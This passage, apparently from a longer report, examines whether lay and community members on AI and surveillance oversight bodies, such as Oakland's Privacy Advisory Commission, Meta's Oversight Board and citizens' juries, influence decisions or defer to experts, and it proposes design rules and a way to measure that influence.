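Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of seven council districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. Two were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). The police must send the commission a yearly report on each surveillance technology. The commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) lists what it can then advise the council: that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs and civil liberties are safe, that its use should stop, or that the policy should change.

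In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million plan to expand the police's network of Flock cameras. Two commissioners, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. Local News Matters reports that they blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission.

In November a council committee split 2–2 on the plan. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, most of them against it, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). In December the full council approved the plan 7–1 (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes.

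By June 2026, only three of the seven people listed the previous September were still on the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, and two newcomers had joined them for that month's meeting. They voted 5–0 to send the yearly report on licence plate readers to the council with a favourable recommendation, finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. The draft minutes in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) list each commissioner's vote by name.

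The October vote was about expansion and this one was about a report on existing use, so the three who stayed had not necessarily changed their minds. But the commission does seem to have become less critical. At the June meeting it voted unanimously on all seven requests and reports from city departments, and the minutes record discussion of only two of them. Some of the others, such as a yearly report on thermal cameras, may have been uncontroversial. The July agenda included a report on allegations that two regional intelligence networks had gained unauthorised access to Flock data.

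The surveillance advisory board in Vallejo, also in California, voted 4–2 to advise the city council against buying gunshot detectors from Flock, according to Vallejo Sun's *Vallejo’s surveillance advisory board codifies opposition to gunshot detection system*. Split votes like this one and Oakland's would be unusual in a mixed court. But these boards consider a few disputed proposals while residents are campaigning about them, so the votes alone don't prove that their members are more independent than lay judges.

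### Other police ethics committees in England

Some English committees have access to more information than the Californian boards. West Yorkshire's police ethics committee covers predictive policing, AI and facial recognition. Its members have security clearance, receive information held by the police and the mayor, and may invite any police employee to provide more information. The original committee dated from 2016, and in 2022 the chief constable and the mayor ordered a review intended to give it the necessary expertise and community representation, according to West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Joint Independent Ethics Committee*.

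Essex's data ethics committee publishes meeting notes that name its members. In November 2025 it discussed the police's use of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The police had commissioned a Cambridge University study, which found a bias in how often the system correctly identified people, according to the committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

At national level, the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee can consider ethical issues in scientific services for the police on its own initiative as well as at the Home Office's request, according to the Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group* (terms of reference, updated September 2025). This gives it some control over its agenda, which San Diego's board lacked when the city bought Flock Nova.

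### Bodies of experts and public figures

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, rules on whether Facebook and Instagram should remove or restore particular posts. Meta has promised to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider policy recommendations, but must answer them publicly. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. The first members included a former prime minister of Denmark, a former editor of the Guardian and many law professors. The board consults the public about cases, but nobody sits on it as an ordinary user.

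Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons, including minority views, but does not name who held those views. It deals with AI when a post is AI-generated or when Meta's software has moderated it. In 2024, for example, it ruled that Meta had been wrong to leave up an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. It cannot make binding decisions about how Meta runs its platforms. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

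Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company, can elect a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic picked the first five trustees, whose backgrounds included AI safety, national security and global development, and the trustees choose their successors. In 2025 they appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director. The trust's votes on directors are binding, but it does not decide which models Anthropic releases. It deliberates in private, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent.

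OpenAI's advisers have less power. In October 2025 the company announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy use of AI looks like, but the company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. A separate commission that OpenAI appointed in 2025 did include the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, and it published its recommendations. It advised on the work of OpenAI's non-profit arm and did not review AI systems.

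The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets up two advisory bodies. The advisory forum represents industry, small firms, civil society and academia. The European Commission appoints its members, and the forum must publish a yearly report. Its civil society seats are for organisations, so they are more like the union and employer seats on a German labour court than seats for ordinary citizens. The scientific panel is made up of independent experts whom the Commission selects for their technical knowledge. It can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides whether to act.

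### Advice ignored and bodies that collapsed

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with experts in technology, policing and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of members voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced despite the vote that it was developing the drones for schools. It paused the project after nine of the 12 members publicly resigned.

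Google cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council little more than a week after announcing its eight members in March 2019, before the council had given any advice. Thousands of employees had objected to including Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants.

In 2018, under a city law, the mayor of New York City appointed a task force to recommend how the city should oversee automated decision systems, software that helps to decide matters such as school places and policing. Its members included city officials, academics and advocates. Some complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used, so they had to discuss rules without knowing what the rules would cover. The task force's final report in November 2019 made mostly general recommendations, and the mayor created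 a post to manage the city's algorithms. A few weeks later, independent researchers and advocates published a more critical report.

The table sorts the bodies by the power they have and by whether the public can read their advice.

| Power | Body | Lay or community members | Public record of disagreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Meta's Oversight Board (single posts only) | None; experts and public figures | Minority views, without names | Meta carries out rulings on posts but can reject policy advice |
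| Binding | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (choice of directors only) | None | None | It has appointed directors |
| Advisory, published | West Midlands Police ethics panel | Some, beside police and academics | Minutes without members' names | Police dropped or changed some projects; no full record |
| Advisory, published | San Diego Privacy Advisory Board | Residents, with several seats for professionals | Votes | Council rejected its advice in 2025, then ended the Flock contract in 2026 |
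| Advisory, published | Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission | Members for each council district | Votes by name | Council overrode its 4–2 vote in 2025 |
| Advisory, published | Vallejo surveillance advisory board | Local members | Vote totals | Advised against gunshot detectors |
| Advisory, published | Essex data ethics committee | Members named, no stated lay seats | Meeting notes | Reviewed police facial recognition in 2025 |
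| Advisory, published | West Yorkshire police ethics committee | Community representation is an aim | Minutes, at least for earlier years | No public tally of advice followed |
| Advisory, published | EU advisory forum | Organisations, including civil society | Yearly report | The Commission is free to disregard its advice |
| Advisory, published | Axon's AI ethics board (2018–22) | None; experts | Public resignations | Axon took its advice in 2019 and ignored it in 2022 |
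| Advisory, published | New York City task force (2018–19) | Advocates, beside officials and academics | Some members complained publicly | City created a post to manage algorithms |
| Advisory, in private | EU scientific panel | None; experts | The Act requires none | Its alerts go to the AI Office |
| Advisory, in private | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | None; experts | None | OpenAI keeps the decision |
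| Advisory, never met | Google's external council (2019) | None; experts and public figures | – | Google cancelled it |

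## Would lay members shape decisions about AI?

Almost nobody has studied how lay members behave on AI oversight bodies, so forecasts have to rely on older panels and the few times citizens have deliberated about AI. Sceptics expect developers and public agencies to use lay members mainly to make their decisions look democratic. Supporters point out that ordinary people have reached sensible and specific conclusions about AI when given time and information.

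### The case that participation is for show

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part and then uses their involvement to justify a project they have little control over. Participation as work, in their terms, is when people improve an AI system without pay, for example by solving the picture puzzles on websites. Participation as consultation is a short project in which developers ask people for their views, and participation as justice is a long partnership in which the people affected help to decide. A community seat on an advisory committee is usually closest to consultation. Sloane and colleagues note that when a city requires workshops before it grants a permit, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what participants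 ask for. Consultation also suits a product sold everywhere poorly, because people in the next town may have different views and asking them costs money.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points out that this scale resembles a much older one. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks citizens' involvement in American public programmes on eight rungs. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, don't count as participation. Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of tokenism, while partnership, delegated power and citizen control give citizens real power. On the placation rung, citizens may advise, but the authorities keep the right to decide. Arnstein's example is an authority that puts a few handpicked people on a board. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets the authorities claim they considered every side while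 only some sides benefit.

By this standard, none of the AI bodies with community members ranks above placation, including the boards in San Diego and Oakland, where residents hold all the seats but the city council decides. However, the ladder ranks citizens' formal power rather than their influence. For example, West Midlands Police shelved a project partly because a purely advisory committee kept criticising it.

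Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why participation so often changes nothing. They analysed 22 documents about three American cases: a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families reported to a child-welfare hotline; police facial recognition in Detroit; and Oakland's surveillance rules. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can process, such as a count of meetings or a list of concerns, and that an objection to a system's existence doesn't fit these forms. They call this the legibility trap.

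Allegheny County reported six meetings about its tool. The "external stakeholders" in the documents were child-welfare staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, and none of the documents lists affected families as participants. Presenters assured attendees that the tool used only data the county already held. Nobody was asked to decide whether poverty should count as a sign that a child is in danger. In Detroit, a campaigner told the city council in 2020 that mostly white cities were banning a technology that the police were using on Black residents. A councillor explaining a vote for the technology instead talked about crime victims who wanted every available tool.

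The Allegheny documents are good evidence that an agency can consult widely without consulting the people it affects. The general theory is harder to assess. Pandey and Saxena picked the cases to illustrate different versions of the trap, and they treat Oakland, where the council must by law consider the privacy commission's recommendation before approving a technology, as a partial escape that leaves the theory intact. It is not clear what evidence would count against the theory. They also conclude that the demands most likely to constrain an agency are missing from every official record they studied. Yet San Diego's board has since advised the council in writing to stop using licence plate readers, and Oakland's commission voted on the record against expanding its camera network. Both objections were public, but the councils had the power to override them and did.

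Other evidence suggests that shared decisions are rare. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) collected 131 AI projects with some documented way for affected people to influence decisions, and classed only three as co-governance. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects but helped develop the model in only nine. Communities led 39 of the projects, though, so some participation goes beyond consultation. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. It probably makes participation in AI look more influential than it is, because it excludes projects that merely claimed to involve people. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes that policymakers are not really listening.

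The sceptics' case is strongest when lay members join after an agency has chosen a system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) therefore recommends that cities involve residents when commissioning and buying AI, not only when collecting feedback on it.

### What citizens have concluded about AI

Supporters rely mostly on mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen partly by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises research finding that mini-publics deliberate well and that elites cannot easily manipulate them by framing an issue in a particular way.

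An Australian citizens' jury on AI in health care is among the best documented. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how a recruitment agency invited 6,000 random households and picked 30 jurors from 109 eligible volunteers, excluding clinicians and people who develop AI. The jurors spent 15 days online and three days together in Sydney in 2023. They learned about cognitive biases, watched talks by four experts and sent them questions. When the jurors still needed more information, the researchers looked for it. The jurors then drafted recommendations in their own words and kept only those supported by at least 24 of the 28 jurors present, as two had fallen ill.

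The jury made 15 recommendations, starting with a national charter for AI in health care under independent governance. The researchers had asked only about detecting and diagnosing disease, but many of the recommendations went further. An editorial in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, noted that the findings were consistent with the views of the Australian Medical Association, which raises the question of what the jury added. Agreement with doctors is not evidence of deference, but the jurors may have deferred to some extent, since the organisers supplied the experts, who were also co-authors of the study. According to the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, the recommendations informed a national policy roadmap. That is the organisers' own account, and it does not show how the roadmap would have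 differed without the jury.

A Swiss assembly reached less conventional conclusions. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on four days of discussion in November 2025 by 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and drew the members by weighted lottery from 177 people willing to attend. The assembly agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

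An AI research centre is unlikely to have steered members towards the levy. But the members also asked for lasting public funding of AI research, and their examples included EPFL, the university that hosted the assembly. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk. The members may already have trusted universities, since 57 per cent of respondents to a survey before the assembly trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and their view of AI became more favourable during the assembly.

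A study with a control group found the same change of view. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) held a deliberative poll for *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, measuring people's opinions before and after they studied and discussed a subject. Participants considered whether public agencies should use AI to place refugees, help people on welfare return to work and decide on parole, and became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The control group makes it likely that the event caused the change, but does not show whether people changed their views because they learned something or because they came to trust the presenters.

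Some conclusions are specific enough for a company to build into a product. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agents had to ask for approval before completing an action. Six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, collaborated on the event.

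Whoever writes the question still has a good deal of control over what lay members can decide. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both are worded as if people will use them. In 2026 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a citizens' assembly how AI could support a self-determined life in old age. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, the assembly proposed an AI chatbot to answer questions about long-term care. The Australian jurors were freer to reject AI, because they were asked under which circumstances, "if any", the health system should use it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly on a much larger question. It would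 be independent of governments and the leading AI companies, and its purpose would be to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

These events show that lay people can form useful judgments about AI. They are weaker evidence about mixed panels, because the experts presented evidence but left the citizens to decide. A community member of an oversight body who disagrees with the experts has to do so in the same meeting, and the experts also vote.

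### What makes deference likelier than in court

The gap in technical knowledge between lay members and experts is wider on an AI body than in most criminal trials. Everyone has some practice in judging whether a person is telling the truth, but few people have had to judge an error rate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also describes AI systems as opaque, meaning that it is unclear why they produce their results. This opacity might help lay members a little. If the engineers on the panel cannot explain the system either, or give different explanations, a lay member has good reason not to defer to any one of them.

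Developers and agencies also hold the information. A German presiding judge has read the whole file and sits on the bench, whereas even the experts on an AI body may see only what the developer chooses to present. In Oakland, according to Pandey and Saxena, a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the privacy commission asked for. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the matter. Missing documents hamper experts too, but an expert who knows what a test report normally contains can notice that a page is missing.

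Making a panel advisory takes away power, but it doesn't necessarily make lay members defer. South Korea's juries are advisory, and they sometimes disagree with judges. Advisory status does, however, give a panel a motive to moderate its advice. A chair can tell a lay member who wants to reject an AI system that the agency will ignore a rejection but might accept a few conditions. This could persuade the member to give way without changing their mind, as could a professional judge's warning in court that the appeal court will see the case differently, and the minutes would then record an approval.

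Lay members are also often a small minority. In Asch's experiments, people conformed far less when one other person in the room gave the right answer, but a single community member among ten experts may have no such ally. Even if that member holds firm, they will lose the vote unless at least half of the experts agree with them.

### What makes it less likely

Many questions about AI concern how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Suppose a city wants software that selects benefit claims for a fraud check. At one setting, the software flags 1,000 claims, 300 of them fraudulent, so 700 honest people wait for their money. At another, it flags 400 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, so 200 honest people wait. An engineer can supply these figures, but engineers aren't trained to decide whether catching 100 more frauds is worth delaying 500 more honest claims.

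Lay members should find it easier to hold their own view on a choice like this. Swedish courts offer some support, since their members disagreed about twice as often in asylum appeals, which leave much to judgment, as in criminal cases in Gothenburg. Lay members and experts may also start further apart on AI than judges and lay judges do on burglary. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, citizens generally put safety ahead of innovation, and the researchers concluded that current policy often doesn't match what the public wants. But the study's questions were about hypothetical rules, and the experts on a given panel may be as cautious as the public.

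However, the choice often reaches a panel as a technical question. If the city asks only whether the fraud software meets its accuracy standard, somebody has already decided how many honest people can be made to wait. Lay members have to notice that decision before their own view of it can matter.

Members who have felt a system's effects bring knowledge that the experts lack, as trade unionists and managers do on German labour courts. A person who has lived on benefits knows what a month's delay does to a household. Such knowledge can correct a model, as it did in Allegheny County. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis in which the county's tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in how often reports about them were taken up. Child-welfare workers reduced it to 9 per cent, partly by making allowances for the tool's limitations. The workers are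 professionals, but their expertise is in families, not statistics. A body gets this benefit only if it recruits people with the relevant experience, and the county's meetings had left out the families.

Repeated service should also build knowledge, but the evidence that it builds influence is the weakest of the three. German administrative lay judges with more years of service did not win more arguments. Members of American medical device panels who had attended more meetings voted against approval more often, but none of them were lay members. Long service can also encourage compliance, as in the Shaanxi court that kept calling the assessors its judges got on with. Many volunteers also leave early, as on Oakland's commission, where four of the seven people left within nine months.

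A typical AI body has one or two community seats and can only advise. Its lay members will therefore probably accept the experts' account of how a system works, judge for themselves whether its risks are acceptable, and rarely change the result.

### Court findings that do not transfer

We can learn almost nothing about AI bodies from the low disagreement rates in European courts, because most criminal verdicts are clear before anyone deliberates. An AI body is more likely to receive proposals that worry somebody. Drug advisory committees, which also deal with doubtful cases, split in at least 60 per cent of votes. A disagreement rate of only 3 per cent would be much more suspicious in an AI panel than in a court.

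The size of lay judges' influence in Gothenburg doesn't transfer to AI panels either. A lay judge there had one vote out of four, which could easily be decisive, but one vote out of 15 rarely is. Swedish lay judges also owed their seats to political parties, not the court. When a company picks the members of its own ethics council, or a mayor can leave seats empty, the members are more like the Shaanxi assessors in this respect.

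Juries and lay judges often lean towards leniency, but that leaning concerns whether to punish a person, so it does not predict whether lay members will be lenient or harsh towards AI systems. The Australian jurors welcomed AI in clinics on strict conditions, and the deliberative poll made people more favourable to it.

The effects of status, standing alone and controlling the agenda are more likely to apply to panels on AI, because researchers have also found them outside courts, in laboratory groups, research ethics committees and grant panels.

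### Which rules would help?

Reformers have proposed many ways to strengthen lay members, and the evidence for them is uneven. The table ranks seven by how well research supports the claim that they increase lay influence.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lay majority or blocking vote | Voting arithmetic; Swedish verdicts | Strong where the decision binds, weak where it is advice |
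| Views recorded before discussion | Conformity experiments; two rounds of scores on PCORI's grant panels | Strong in the laboratory, promising in practice |
| Access to files | Survey of German administrative lay judges | Moderate, since keen members may both read more and argue better |
| Separate lay panel | Citizens' juries and assemblies | Good for independence, weak for effect on decisions |
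| Published dissents | Korean courts, where judges must explain why they depart from a jury | Indirect |
| Independent technical advice | The effect of one ally in Asch's experiments; West Midlands | Indirect |
| Lay members speak first | Inference from the conformity experiments | Weak |

A blocking vote on an advisory body blocks only the advice, unless a law or contract requires the body's approval before anyone buys or uses the system. Oakland's ordinance is weaker than this, because the council must consider the commission's advice but may reject it. A lay majority can also fail if the organisation under review chooses the lay members.

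Recording views beforehand takes very little effort. Each member writes down a decision and a reason before the meeting, and the chair reads them all out before discussion begins. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiments, people who had written down their own answer conformed far less. Written views would also provide most of the benefit of a rule that lay members speak first, without making the least confident people start.

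For an AI body, access to files means access to test results, error reports, contracts and complaints, as well as the developer's slides. German judges worry that the file could prejudice lay people before the trial, but this hardly applies to an AI body, because no trial follows at which the panel would hear the evidence afresh. Files are of little use to volunteers who have no time to read them or nobody to explain them. An independent adviser can help with that and can be the ally that a lone objector needs. But members may then defer to the adviser instead. When the West Midlands committee recruited statisticians, one member felt they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. Asking the adviser to set out the strongest case on each side, without a recommendation, would reduce the risk of deference.

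Publishing dissents puts pressure on whoever makes the final decision, probably most when that person has to answer them, as Korean judges must answer a jury whose verdict they reject. The councils in San Diego and Oakland overrode published advice without much difficulty. Publishing members' names also carries a risk. In Taiwan, the public blamed citizen judges for a sentence they may have opposed, and a lay member who lives near the police station may not want to be named as its critic. A body could publish the reasons without the names.

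Citizens who deliberate on their own don't have to contradict an expert colleague, and the Australian and Swiss events suggest that they can produce detailed recommendations. But officials can more easily disregard the result. In October 2025, Stanford's lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the state's legislature voted a few months later to repeal significant portions of the law. The deliberation had no formal role in that decision.

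The two arrangements could be combined. A lay panel would hear the evidence and write down its conclusions, and a mixed panel that included some of its members would then have to accept them or give reasons for rejecting them. The lay members would join the mixed panel with allies and a settled position. Córdoba's rule that lay judges first deliberate among themselves is a small version of this, but nobody has yet measured its effect.

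### A check that a body could run on itself

A panel that makes decisions about AI can find out whether its lay members have any influence by recording all its members' views before each discussion. Suppose it makes 40 decisions in two years, each to approve or reject a system. In 30 of them, most of the lay members and most of the experts start on the same side. In the other 10, the two majorities start on opposite sides, and the final decision matches the lay majority's view in 2.

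Lay members disagreed with the experts in 10 of the 40 decisions and got their way in 2, a success rate of 20 per cent. Dividing by all 40 decisions would give 5 per cent and make them look almost powerless, even though they had no disagreement to win in the other 30. A chair could also exaggerate their influence by announcing that 32 of the 40 decisions matched the lay members' first view, since that count includes those 30.

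Ten disagreements are too few for a firm conclusion. The data fit reasonably well with any underlying rate of lay members prevailing from about 6 to 51 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval, by Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

| Disagreements | Lay side prevails | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 6–51% |
| 40 | 8 | 20% | 11–35% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13–29% |

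At this pace, the body would take eight years to record 40 disagreements. Several bodies with similar rules could reach that number sooner by pooling their figures, provided they all recorded views in the same way. The interval also assumes that the disagreements are unrelated. If all ten concerned one police force's cameras, the interval would be too narrow.

Half may not be the right target. Suppose the body has three lay members and nine experts, and decides by majority. The lay side then needs at least four experts to win. In one of its two successes, four experts may have agreed with all three lay members from the start, so that the lay votes turned an expert minority into a majority of seven to five. In the other, only one expert may have agreed at first, in which case the lay members must have won over at least three more. Members' first views show whether the lay side won through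 its votes or by persuading experts.

The eight defeats also need a closer look. After each decision, the body could privately ask the lay members what they would now decide on their own. If most still hold their first view, they judged independently and lost the vote. If most have changed their minds, the body should ask what convinced them. Those who can explain the argument in their own words were probably persuaded, while those who can name only the person who made it were probably deferring.

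Real panels also compromise, for instance by approving a system with conditions. The body should decide in advance how to count such outcomes, or its staff will be tempted to count every added condition as a success for the lay side. It should also track whether each decision is carried out. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) treats participation as influence that can be traced to a change in an AI system or the rules around it. On that definition, a recommendation that follows the lay side counts only once the developer or agency has acted on it, so the two successes may fall to one or none.
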